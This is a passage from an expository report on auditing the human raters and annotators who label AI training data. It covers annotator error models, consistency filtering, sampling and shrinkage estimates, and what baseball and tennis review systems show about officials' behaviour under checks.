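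The first step marks 80 jokes as harmless. The second estimates that the fifth annotator wrongly flagged 30 of them, a false-alarm rate of 37.5%, and that the other four made no errors. The third step changes nothing at those rates, so the calculation stops. The model now fits the labels exactly, and an auditor would see no sign of a problem. More jokes of the same kind would only make the estimate of 37.5% more precise. If four of the five annotators had held the minority view instead, the model's estimate would have been that the remaining one missed 60% of the offensive jokes.

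A second annotator with the minority view would give the auditor a clue. If two people independently raised false alarms on 30 of the 80 jokes each (37.5%), they would both flag about 11 of the same jokes. Here they would flag the same 30, so they can't be making independent mistakes. But two annotators who had misunderstood the instructions in the same way would produce the same pattern.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items got five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid and Skene's model and four other methods still recovered the majority's view but missed the minority's more often.

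The paper's alternative, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group. It recovered both groups' views fairly well, and its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed one truth. It was less accurate for the minority group, partly because that group's labels were scarce. With five labels per item, about a third of the items would have none from the minority. It also overestimated disagreement when the groups agreed on nearly everything.

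The simulation favours NUTMEG because the simulated annotators fit the model's assumption that everyone in a group shares one view. Real groups are less uniform. The developer also has to know which groups matter before fitting the model.

### Asking raters for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The study counts a label as an error if everyone who chose it later rejected their own reason.

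According to the first sentence in one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each; according to the second, they could cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the first implied the second, but all four later rejected that reason. Two chose "neither", since the first sentence gives a low price but no maximum, and everyone accepted their reasons. The fourth chose "contradicts", because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5. That annotator later rejected the reason too, although two of the other three accepted it. The study therefore counts "contradicts" as an error, but would have counted it as valid if its rule had been acceptance by most of the other annotators.

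The annotators accepted 88.6% of their own 1,933 reasons, but 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that none of the annotators who chose it still defended. Agreement was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 among labels whose annotators stood by their reasons, and to 0.69 among labels whose reasons most colleagues accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing the labels that colleagues reject leaves less to disagree about. But even after removing those labels, the pairs still had an average of 1.28 labels each, so some of the disagreement seems to have been genuine.

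The researchers drew their sentences from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the 37.6% isn't a typical error rate. The method relies on people recognising their own mistakes. A rater with a firm misconception will approve the same bad reason twice, and an unsure one may give up a good reading that few others share after seeing what three colleagues wrote. The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per pair of sentences, and chatbot responses are usually much longer than that pair.

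### One shared truth or several?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to ask whether the annotators were all aiming at one truth. Their model splits the chance of an error into parts:

log-odds of an error = baseline + case difficulty + rater's stable tendency + momentary noise

A confusing sentence makes every rater more likely to make a mistake. A rater's stable tendency, such as carelessness or unusual strictness, affects all of that person's labels. Momentary noise, such as distraction, can change a rater's answer from one day to the next.

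They fitted versions of the model with two definitions of an error. One assumes a shared truth and counts any label that differs from the consensus as an error. Under that definition, an average rater has about an 18% chance of error on an average case. Case difficulty has the largest effect, and a case one standard deviation harder than average raises the chance to 32%. A rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average raises it to 23%, and a round of labelling one standard deviation worse than average raises it to 22%.

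When each rater is judged against their own truth, an error is a label whose reason that rater later rejected. The odds of this kind of error vary widely between raters, with a standard deviation of 1.19 on the log-odds scale, but hardly at all between cases, where it is 0.05. Ambiguous cases made raters' odds of departing from the consensus about nine times as high, but lowered their odds of rejecting their own reasons by about a third.

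To test whether there is one truth or several, Chew and his co-authors looked at which annotators accepted each other's reasons. If there is one truth, acceptance should depend mainly on the case. If there are several, some pairs of annotators should regularly accept each other's reasons and other pairs should regularly reject them. The standard deviation was 0.97 between cases, 1.08 between the people judging the reasons and 0.48 between particular pairings. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth.

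The evidence for individual truths is weaker than it sounds. By the paper's own criterion, variance between the writers of reasons, and between pairings, should be much larger than variance between cases. Instead, the variance between cases (0.94) is about four times that between pairings (0.23), and the variance between writers is close to zero (0.02). The 16 pairings also include the four in which annotators judged their own reasons, so some of the 0.23 could come from annotators favoring their own work. The large differences between raters in the individual version may only mean that some people admit mistakes more readily than others. Chew and his co-authors describe their test as evidence toward individual truths, not proof, and four annotators and one task are too few to prove them. The data fit a mixture, in which some sentences were hard for everyone and some annotators also had their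 own standards.

The answer affects how a developer should spend money. If hard cases cause most of the disagreement, clearer cases and instructions should reduce it. If raters have different standards, the developer may want to keep the whole spread of labels, which takes more raters. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on sentence pairs that each had labels from 100 people. With about ten labels per pair, a model predicted the share of people choosing each label nearly as well as it did with all 100. The model needed 20 to 50 labels per pair to learn which pairs people disagreed about.

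### Does filtering for consistency remove minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a rater has a stable view before deciding how to combine different views. Their filter reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. But a filter like this may remove people who have unusual opinions or who were torn over hard cases.

A consistency filter compares raters with themselves, so it would keep someone who always disagrees with the majority. Ghafouri and his co-authors also tested whether race, sex, age, education, income, politics and other traits predicted inconsistency among 97 annotators, and found that these traits explained almost none of it. A filter would therefore be unlikely to remove many more people from one of these groups than from another. The researchers acknowledge that excluding raters can discard useful labels, and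 suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight as a gentler option.

That reply works when a rater sees the same item twice, but PluriHarms has no repeated items. It instead measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that annotator's scores. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so an annotator who separates a mild request from a serious one will look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score.

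The less consistent annotators were more lenient, so filtering them out also removed a point of view, though not a demographic group. In simulations with panels of five, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

Even with repeated items, a thoughtful rater can look unreliable on hard cases. A rater who slightly favours response A might choose it 70% of the time. That rater will give the same answer twice only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Comparing raters' repeat rates on the same items is therefore fairer than setting one cut-off for everyone. If nearly all raters waver on an item, the cause is more likely to be the item than the raters.

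### Five questions, in order

An auditor can combine these methods by asking five questions about a disputed label. The cheap and decisive ones come first.

1. Is there a valid reference answer? If so, score the label against it, allowing for errors in the reference itself. The remaining questions are for cases without one.
2. Does the rater repeat the verdict when the same case comes back? Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving at least 20 other items in between. A changed verdict points to a slip or to the lack of a settled view.
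3. Does the verdict survive rewording? One of their annotators gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points.
4. Is the stated reason valid? It should describe the response accurately and bear on the question the rater was asked. Someone who doesn't know which label it supported in the vote, or how many people agreed, should judge it.
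5. Do the instructions settle the matter? If they do, a label that goes against them is an error for the purposes of the project. If they don't, the raters have a genuine disagreement.

The same questions should be asked about the majority's labels, because four people can share a bad reason as easily as one person can have it.

Suppose five annotators compare two responses to a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Four prefer the response that helped, and the fifth prefers the refusal. Their instructions say to choose the more helpful response unless it would cause harm.

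No test can establish whether a chatbot should help with such a game, so there is no reference answer. In a later session, the auditor shows the fifth annotator the same pair again, along with seven similar pairs, and the annotator chooses the refusal all eight times, as before. Someone choosing at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of repeating all eight choices. The auditor then swaps the order of the responses and rewords the request so that players "try to topple" the government, and the annotator still prefers the refusal.

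The auditor next checks the annotator's reason. If the annotator says that the helpful response explains how to attack a real building, the auditor can read the response and see that it only describes the rules of a game. The label is then an error, even if the annotator repeats it consistently. If the annotator instead says that a chatbot shouldn't help turn political violence into entertainment, the reason is valid because it describes the response fairly and concerns harm. The other four annotators' reason, that the violence is fictional and nobody gets hurt, is also valid.

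The instructions don't specify whether fiction can count as harmful, so neither side has made an error. The developer can keep both labels or make a rule, for instance that fiction is acceptable unless it contains usable instructions for violence. Under that rule, choosing the refusal in a later case like this one would be an error, even if the annotator's opinion of such games hasn't changed. Labels made before the rule shouldn't count against anyone.

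## How should an audit of AI raters be designed?

An auditor can use those five questions to settle a single disputed label, but an auditor with thousands of labels must first choose which ones to check. The obvious choice is the labels somebody has already objected to. Baseball shows what happens when complaints decide what gets checked, because major-league players could challenge ball-strike calls for the whole 2026 season and cameras also tracked the pitches that nobody challenged.

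### Why complaints can't give an error rate

Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one whenever the cameras show the umpire was right. According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players made 10,557 challenges during the season, and 5,686 of them (54%) succeeded. Yet FanGraphs found that umpires got 92.83% of all called pitches right in 2025. As in the spring 2025 trial, the challenged calls were a poor sample of all calls.

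Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, counted 354,722 called pitches eligible for review in 2026. Players challenged about 3% of them. If every unchallenged call was right, umpires were wrong only 1.6% of the time. If umpires were wrong as often as in 2025, they made about 25,400 mistakes, and challenges corrected fewer than a quarter of them. The estimates based on 2025 are rough because the league changed the strike zone between the two seasons.

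The share of challenged calls that the cameras overturn depends on three things:

overturned share = (e × h) / [e × h + (1 − e) × f]

Here *e* is the umpires' error rate, *h* is the share of wrong calls that players challenge, and *f* is the share of correct calls that they challenge. With the 2025 error rate and the 2026 totals, *h* is about 22% and *f* about 1.5%. If umpires then made half as many mistakes, the share of challenged calls that are overturned would fall from 54% to 36%. If umpires stayed the same but players challenged twice as many correct calls, it would fall to 37%. An auditor who saw only the results of challenges couldn't tell whether umpires had become much more accurate or players had started challenging more correct calls.

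Players' habits could easily change, because many challenge too cautiously. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues worked out when a team should challenge, weighing the runs it might gain against the value of saving the challenge for later. Applying this policy to 983 games from the second half of the season raised challenges from 4.59 to 6.14 a game and lowered the overturned share from 54.7% to 43.8%, although the umpires' calls were the same.

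The overturned share also depends on who challenges the call. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, so an umpire whom catchers challenged unusually often would tend to look worse. Catchers may have the best view, but some of the gap between them and batters may arise because umpires make mistakes at different rates on balls and strikes. Batters challenge called strikes, while catchers and pitchers challenge called balls.

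The stakes of a call also affect whether players challenge it. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to mid-June, reports that 58.9% of challenged calls were overturned on the first pitch to a batter and 38.3% on a full count. A call on a full count either puts the batter out or gives him a walk, so players have good reason to challenge even when they doubt they will win.

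Players let some nontrivial mistakes stand. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge left, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers about 31% to 65%. In the second half of the season, players recovered about a third of the runs they could have gained by correcting every wrong call against them.

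A developer who rechecks only disputed labels has the same problem. Suppose two annotators each label 1,000 replies as harmful or harmless, every reply has a correct answer, and they disagree about 100 replies. Exactly one annotator is right about each of those 100, so the developer will find that half of the disputed labels are wrong, however accurate the annotators are. If both annotators are wrong about another 30 replies, the developer will miss all 60 wrong labels, and will probably treat them as especially reliable because the annotators agreed.

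### What a random sample adds

If an auditor picks calls at random, the share that are wrong estimates the error rate, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. If 7.2% of a random sample of 1,000 calls were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5.6% to 8.8%.

The auditor can still check more of the difficult cases, as long as the final figure weights each kind of case by its share of all cases. FanGraphs divides pitches into those within one ball's width of the edge of the strike zone and the rest. In 2025 the close pitches made up 39.5% of the total, and umpires got 82.2% of them right, compared with 99.73% of the others. Weighting these two accuracy rates by each group's share of pitches gives the overall accuracy, about 92.8%.

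Umpires hardly ever miss easy pitches, so an auditor learns little from checking many of them. The most efficient sample would take about 83% of its calls from close pitches and would need only half as many calls as a simple random sample for the same precision. The auditor would then have to weight the results by how common close and easy pitches are, because the unweighted estimate of umpires' accuracy would be too low, at about 85%.

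Disputed labels can serve as the equivalent of close pitches in baseball. A developer could recheck most of them, add a random sample of the labels that annotators agreed on, and weight the results from each group by its share of all labels. The sample of agreed labels shouldn't be too small, because the developer doesn't know in advance that errors are rare among them.

### Four kinds of check

Rechecking a random sample of finished work shows how often raters are wrong overall, but it requires experts, and the sample rarely includes enough of any one rater's work to judge that person. An audit can combine this check with three others.

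| Check | What it measures | Does it need a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of finished work | The overall error rate | Yes, obtained afterwards |
| Hidden check items | Missed errors and false alarms, by rater or group | Yes, obtained beforehand |
| Repeated items | Inconsistency | No |
| Matched pairs | The effect of one feature, such as length | No |

For all four, software should assign the work at random among qualified raters, so that nobody seems more accurate just because they picked easier items. (A later section explains how to adjust for this when random assignment isn't possible.)

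A check item is a case with a known reference answer that the auditor mixes into a rater's ordinary work. It should resemble that work in length, subject and difficulty. Very easy items aren't enough, since half of the photograph sorters whose accuracy fell sharply had passed the attention checks. To get realistic items, the auditor can pick finished cases at random, have experts answer them without seeing the original verdicts, and send them to other raters.

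It is harder to include enough rare flaws. If 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, the auditor needs about 5,000 randomly chosen check items to get 100 harmful ones. Making half of the check items harmful cuts that to 200. But if one item in twenty is a check, harmful actions rise from 2% to 4.4% of what the overseer sees, and an overseer who notices may start blocking more readily. If only one item in 200 is a check, the share rises to 2.2%, but the audit takes ten times as long. In either case, the auditor should report missed errors and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure would depend on the artificial mix of harmful and harmless items.

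Repeated items show whether a rater gives the same answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends such retests to find items that people rate inconsistently, and random ordering to measure how much the order of items matters. Raters' standards can also drift over months, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests countering this with calibration tasks and periodic audits. Raters might remember items from an earlier audit, so dividing a large set of check items into random batches and using a new batch each time is safer. Because the batches are random, they will differ in difficulty only by chance.

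### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of the same case that differ only in the feature being tested. To test the effect of length, one version might include extra sentences that add no information. For dialect, someone fluent in both dialects could write the same reply in each. For a named author, only the name above the text changes.

Suppose raters approve or reject 1,000 replies, each in a short and a long version. The same rater judges both versions of a reply, weeks apart and in random order. The two verdicts match for 910 replies. For 60 the rater approves only the long version, and for 30 only the short one, so the approval rate is three percentage points higher for long versions. The test for length bias uses only the 90 replies whose verdict changed. A 60–30 split is about 3.2 standard errors from an even one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

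If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 short replies with 1,000 unrelated long ones, with about half approved, a three-point difference in approval rates would have been 1.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from the effect of differences in the replies' quality.

It is hard to change only one thing between two versions of a reply. A reply rewritten in another dialect may also become clearer or more formal, and extra sentences may make a reply seem more careful. The auditor should have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test compare the versions, and should use many replies so that one clumsy rewrite can't produce the result. Raters who see both versions close together may also guess what the auditor is testing.

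Matched short and long versions of a reply reveal a bias but don't show which verdict was right. If the auditor plants the same error in both versions of some replies, the results will also show whether extra length makes raters more willing to approve replies in general or worse at spotting errors.

### What to record

The software should record each verdict together with:

- a code for the rater and one for the exact version of the item
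- when the rater opened the item and when they answered
- the item's position in the session and the time since the last break
- which response came first, if there were two
- the version of the instructions in force
- any items the rater skipped

The instructions version is easy to forget, but without it a change in the rules can look like drift in the raters.

Without these records, nobody can do the analysis later. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference data sets available to researchers often include the time of each label but don't reliably identify the rater. They usually omit time on task, breaks and workload, and often omit details of how the platform distributed tasks. An outsider with such a data set couldn't compare a tired annotator's labels with the same person's earlier ones, or tell one careless annotator from fifty slightly careless ones.

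### How many check items does an audit need?

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a rater who is wrong 8% of the time from one who is wrong 10% of the time. The number of check items needed for each rater is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With 8% and 10%, the answer is about 3,200.

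An umpire makes 3,200 calls in fewer than 30 games, and the cameras score them all. If one in twenty of an annotator's items is a check and each item takes three minutes, completing 3,200 checks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. By then the instructions, the models and the annotator's skill will probably have changed.

Large differences between raters are much easier to find than small ones. About 70 check items per rater are enough to tell a rater who is wrong 25% of the time from one who is wrong 8% of the time. A modest audit can identify the raters who urgently need help, but it can't rank the rest.

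An audit needs far fewer items per person to compare groups of raters than to compare individuals. Suppose 200 raters each answer 100 check items. Half work under one set of instructions and are wrong 8% of the time, and the other half work under another set and are wrong 10% of the time. Each group gives 10,000 answers, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points. The two-point gap is about five standard errors, so the auditor would be very unlikely to miss it.

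That calculation treats all 20,000 answers as independent, but answers from the same rater are alike because some people are more careful than others. If the raters' true error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the gap is only about 3.6 standard errors, which is still strong evidence. The auditor could get stronger evidence from the same number of answers by checking more raters on fewer items each. With 400 raters answering 50 items each, the gap would be about 4.1 standard errors.

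If everyone answers the same 100 questions, the two groups face equal difficulty, but the result may not hold for other questions. For example, one set of instructions might happen to be clearer about a topic that comes up in ten of those questions. Drawing each rater's questions at random from a large collection reduces that risk.

An audit will usually detect a bias that many raters share, or a problem with their instructions, long before it can rank individual raters. Finding these shared problems is also more useful for training data, because majority voting removes most of the effect of one rater's quirks but not a bias that many raters share.

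### Estimating one rater's error rate

Developers will still want a figure for each rater, if only to decide whom to train. The raw error rate is a poor measure when there are few check items. In May 2026, ESPN (2026) ranked umpires by the share of their challenged calls that the cameras had overturned, from lowest to highest. The first-place umpire had faced one challenge and the second-place umpire four. The third had faced 23, and the cameras had overturned six of those calls.

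A technique called shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each person's result toward the average, and it pulls harder when there is less evidence:

estimated error rate = (errors + w × pool average) / (items + w)

The weight *w* works like adding *w* check items on which the rater made errors at the average rate. Suppose a rater makes 10 errors in 50 items, the average for all raters is 8%, and *w* is 100. The estimate is (10 + 8) / (50 + 100), or 12%, rather than the raw 20%. If the same rater had made 200 errors in 1,000 items, the estimate would be 18.9%, because luck affects the error rate less in a larger sample.

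For the rater in the example, who made ten errors in 50 items, the formula predicts about six in the next 50. The prediction is lower because some of those errors may have been bad luck. Among 200 raters whose true error rate was exactly 8%, about one would make ten or more errors in 50 items by luck, and an auditor who looks for the worst score will find that person.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how many runs a team can expect to score in rare situations. They also arrived at a weight of 100, by testing which value best predicted the results of later seasons. An auditor can choose a weight in a similar way, by making estimates from some of the check items and testing which weight best predicts the results on the rest. A weight of 100 suits a group of raters whose true error rates average 8% with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, as in the calculation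 above. If the raters' true error rates vary more than that, the weight should be lower.

With the same weight and the season's average of 54%, the formula gives about 53% for each of the top two umpires on ESPN's list and 49% for the third, who moves into first place. These figures still cover only the calls that players chose to challenge. Lee and colleagues had tracking data for every call, but they declined to use their results from one partial season to assess any individual umpire.

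Until there is more evidence, shrinkage can also understate the error rate of a rater who really is wrong 20% of the time. A rater with 10 errors in 50 items gets an estimate of 12%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 18%. The sensible response is to give that rater more check items before deciding anything.

### False alarms

An auditor who tests enough raters will find some who look biased only by chance. If 200 unbiased raters each take one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten will fail it. If the auditor tests each of them for five biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for a famous author, there will be about 50 false alarms.

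Most of the raters an audit flags can be unbiased. Suppose 10 of the 200 raters are biased, and a test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags about 5% of the other 190. It will flag eight biased raters and nine or ten unbiased ones.

The simplest remedy is to test the flagged raters again with new items. About six of the eight biased raters would fail again, but probably no more than one of the unbiased ones. Reanalyzing the old items would not help, because raters flagged by chance would be flagged again. The drawback of retesting is that the two rounds together find about six of the ten biased raters, while the first round alone finds eight.

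The auditor can also require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 20,000 tries. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real biases.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the share of flagged results that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no bigger than

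(its position in the list / number of tests) × acceptable share of false alarms

Every result up to that point counts. With 1,000 tests and an acceptable false-positive share of 10%, the twentieth p-value would have to be 0.002 or less. If the list stopped there, the auditor could expect about two of the 20 results to be false positives. That error rate is reasonable if the next step is a retest or a conversation, but not if it is dismissal.

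It also helps to ask fewer questions, for instance by testing only two or three biases across all raters together. Only those group tests have enough check items to give a clear answer.

### What AI companies publish about their raters

These are ordinary methods, and some AI companies and their suppliers may already use them, but outsiders can seldom tell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though both the questions and the list of companies had changed.

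Three of the questions cover where new human-generated training data came from, what instructions the people who produced it received, and how the company paid and protected them. No question covers how often their judgments were wrong, so a company could score 100 without publishing an error rate. Wan and colleagues also scored only companies that develop models, not specialist suppliers of human-made data such as Turing and Mercor.

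OpenAI's study of planted bugs tested some of the company's own annotators, but only on code review, and it reported no error rate for the labels used in training.

Academic researchers publish more, but still too little for a reader to judge the labels. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They used an AI model to extract the details, after checking that it agreed with their final answers about as well as two people agreed with each other.

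The papers usually reported how the researchers recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and the number of items labelled (86.0%). They much less often released the instructions (34.1%) or reported whether annotators had any training (18.7%). Papers that used people to evaluate a model's outputs often based their main conclusions on those evaluations, yet they gave less detail about quality control than papers that built data sets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that researchers may have carried out checks that they didn't report.

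A developer that published an error rate for its raters would also need to say how it chose the items, how many there were, and where the reference answers came from. The choice of items can change the rate. Umpires in 2025 were right about 93% of the time on all called pitches, but 82% of the time on close ones.

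## Does being checked change how raters judge?

Raters in an audit know or suspect that someone is checking them. If this changes how they judge, the audit's error rate may not hold for their unchecked work. Baseball umpires seemed to favour pitchers of their own race only in parks without cameras to grade their calls, and a similar bias among basketball referees seemed to disappear after a newspaper reported it, but neither result is secure. Later studies of tennis and baseball provide better evidence, mostly about which mistakes officials make rather than how many.

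### Line calls under review

Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces at some tennis tournaments before March 2006, when players on the men's tour first gained the right to challenge calls. Almog and colleagues could therefore compare officials' calls with Hawk-Eye data from both before and after review was introduced. The November 2026 revision of their study covers 698 matches, 109 before review and 589 after. Under review, officials still made each call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, but if a player challenged, a stadium screen showed everyone where the ball had landed.

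The records include each bounce and the winner of each point but not the officials' calls, so the economists had to infer them. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for instance, the officials must have called it in. The economists also had to match the tour's list of challenges to the right points, and video replays showed that they had matched 136 of 143 challenges correctly.

Officials were more willing to call a close ball "in" when their calls could be reviewed. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. In a test suited to the small number of tournaments, neither change is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.052 and p = 0.256), but the difference between the two changes is (p = 0.034). That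 difference shrinks by about a third and is no longer significant when the comparison includes only tournaments observed both with and without review.

The table gives the number of mistakes per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line, before any statistical adjustment.

| | Without review | With review, initial calls | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
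| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

After allowing for differences between matches, the estimated fall in initial mistakes is 1.1 points, with a 95% range from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. It isn't clear that officials became more accurate. But they don't seem to have relaxed because the machine would catch their mistakes, which was one of the worries about review. Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 version of the study as showing that review reduced errors on close calls, but the revised version no longer firmly supports that. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the fastest and closest calls, mistakes rose by 7.3 points.

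### Why officials called more balls in

Almog and his co-authors think officials wanted to avoid an argument. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger normally wins the point. If it shows that a ball called out was in, the call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that decision too.

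Officials became more likely to call balls in, even though review corrected 34% of the balls they wrongly called in and only 22% of those they wrongly called out. So they weren't simply avoiding the mistake that review corrected most often.

The officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out. Without review, they wrongly called balls out much more often than they wrongly called them in, but under review the two mistakes were almost equally common. The shift grew month by month, as one would expect if they were learning.

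Calls within a single match help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. After a reversal, officials shifted their calls away from the kind of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed. The shift per additional reversal was 8.9 percentage points larger for wrong "out" calls than for wrong "in" calls (p = 0.032), which favours the argument-avoiding explanation. But when the economists compared reversals with challenges in which Hawk-Eye had upheld the call, the difference between the two kinds of mistake was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

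### A new way of grading umpires

In 2025 Major League Baseball changed how it graded umpires without changing the strike zone. The league compares umpires' calls with camera measurements but excuses some mistakes near the edge of the zone. According to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025), it used to excuse strike calls on pitches up to two inches outside the zone, and it now excuses mistakes within three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025) repeated a report in The Athletic that the old allowance also covered two inches inside the zone, but The Athletic later corrected that claim.

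The correction matters because it means that the league moved the allowance as well as shrinking it.

| Call | Grade before 2025 | Grade since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike, on a pitch one inch outside the zone | Excused | Error |
| Ball, on a pitch half an inch inside the zone | Error | Excused |

Under the old rule, an umpire who was unsure about a close pitch was safer calling a strike. If pitches are spread evenly around the edge of the zone, an umpire gets the best grade by placing the boundary between balls and strikes in the middle of the allowance. The middle was one inch outside the zone under the old rule and is exactly on the edge under the new one. An umpire with a σ of one inch (σ measures how wide the uncertain region is) would make about 27% more graded errors by keeping the old boundary than by moving to the new one.

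Umpires did start calling more balls. FanGraphs scored their calls against the zone in the league's public tracking data, without the league's allowance, and found that accuracy rose from 92.53% in 2024 to a record 92.83% in 2025. But accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 points. About 68% of called pitches were outside the zone, so accuracy on those must have risen by roughly 1.2 points. In the first weeks of the 2025 season, 44.9% of pitches near the edge were true strikes, but umpires called strikes on only 42.7% of pitches near the edge.

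The new grading probably caused only part of this shift. Accuracy inside the zone had already fallen in each of the three previous seasons, though by much less. The effect on games was small. CBS Sports estimated that calls changed on less than one pitch a game, and teams scored almost exactly as many runs as the year before.

Accuracy figures from different scorers aren't directly comparable. For roughly the same weeks of 2025, CBS Sports reported that just over 88% of calls were right, while FanGraphs reported 92.63%. UmpScorecards changed the zone it scores against in 2026 without rescoring earlier seasons, so its figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable either.

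### The first season of challenges

In 2026 players could appeal umpires' calls to the cameras, and the umpires' calls shifted again. Lee and colleagues projected the trend of the previous eleven seasons forward one year and compared it with umpires' actual calls in 2026, up to 24 August, using the ABS zone as a fixed reference.

The bottom and both sides of the zone that umpires called were closer to the machine's than the trend predicted, while the top edge stayed on trend. The value of σ also stayed on trend, which means that umpires had moved their boundary without becoming more consistent than expected.

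This shift reduced wrong strike calls far more than wrong ball calls. In 2026, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9% from 2015 to 2025, though part of that drop reflects the longer trend. The share of four-seam fastballs just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls stayed at about 15%. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrong ball calls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

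Umpires also kept calling a wide zone with three balls and a narrow one with two strikes. Since the whole zone shrank, their calls with three balls and no strikes moved closer to the machine's zone, while those with no balls and two strikes could move further from it. All-Star batters' advantage over other batters narrowed.

Lee and his co-authors warn that the league introduced challenges and a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. Umpires may have been following the new definition rather than trying to avoid being overturned. Every umpire came under the system at once, so there was no comparison group. The 2025 grading change may also have contributed, because its apparent effect was still growing when that season ended. A trend line fitted to eleven seasons would barely reflect a change in the last one.

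Individual corrections give more direct evidence. The researchers compared an umpire's calls after a successful challenge with calls after an unsuccessful one in the same game. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary moved outward (p = 0.014), mainly at the edge the pitch had crossed. After ABS changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inward, but that could have been chance (p = 0.145). Neither shift was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although a small effect could have lasted.

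Umpires may also respond to who is likely to challenge them. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and others, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as evidence that uneven pressure from challenges can shift an umpire's threshold during a game.

### When the machine is taken away

When calls are reviewed, a person still makes the first decision. Some minor leagues instead gave umpires a machine's ball-strike calls during the game, and some of those umpires later had to work without the machine. *Essays on Human Capital* (Cho, 2024) compares this latter group with umpires who had never had the machine, using data on more than 62,000 games from 2017 to 2023.

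Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the machine. When umpires went back to working without it, accuracy fell to 2.0 points below its original level. The shortfall was 3.6 points in an umpire's first game back and still 1.0 point by the end of that season.

Lack of practice would explain only part of this drop. After the pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, minor-league umpires' accuracy fell by about 0.8 points relative to that of major-league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. How long umpires used the machine also seems to matter, since those who had used it for one game lost only about 0.3 points.

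The most skilled umpires lost 4.7 points, while the least skilled lost 0.9, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, since unusually good scores are often partly luck.

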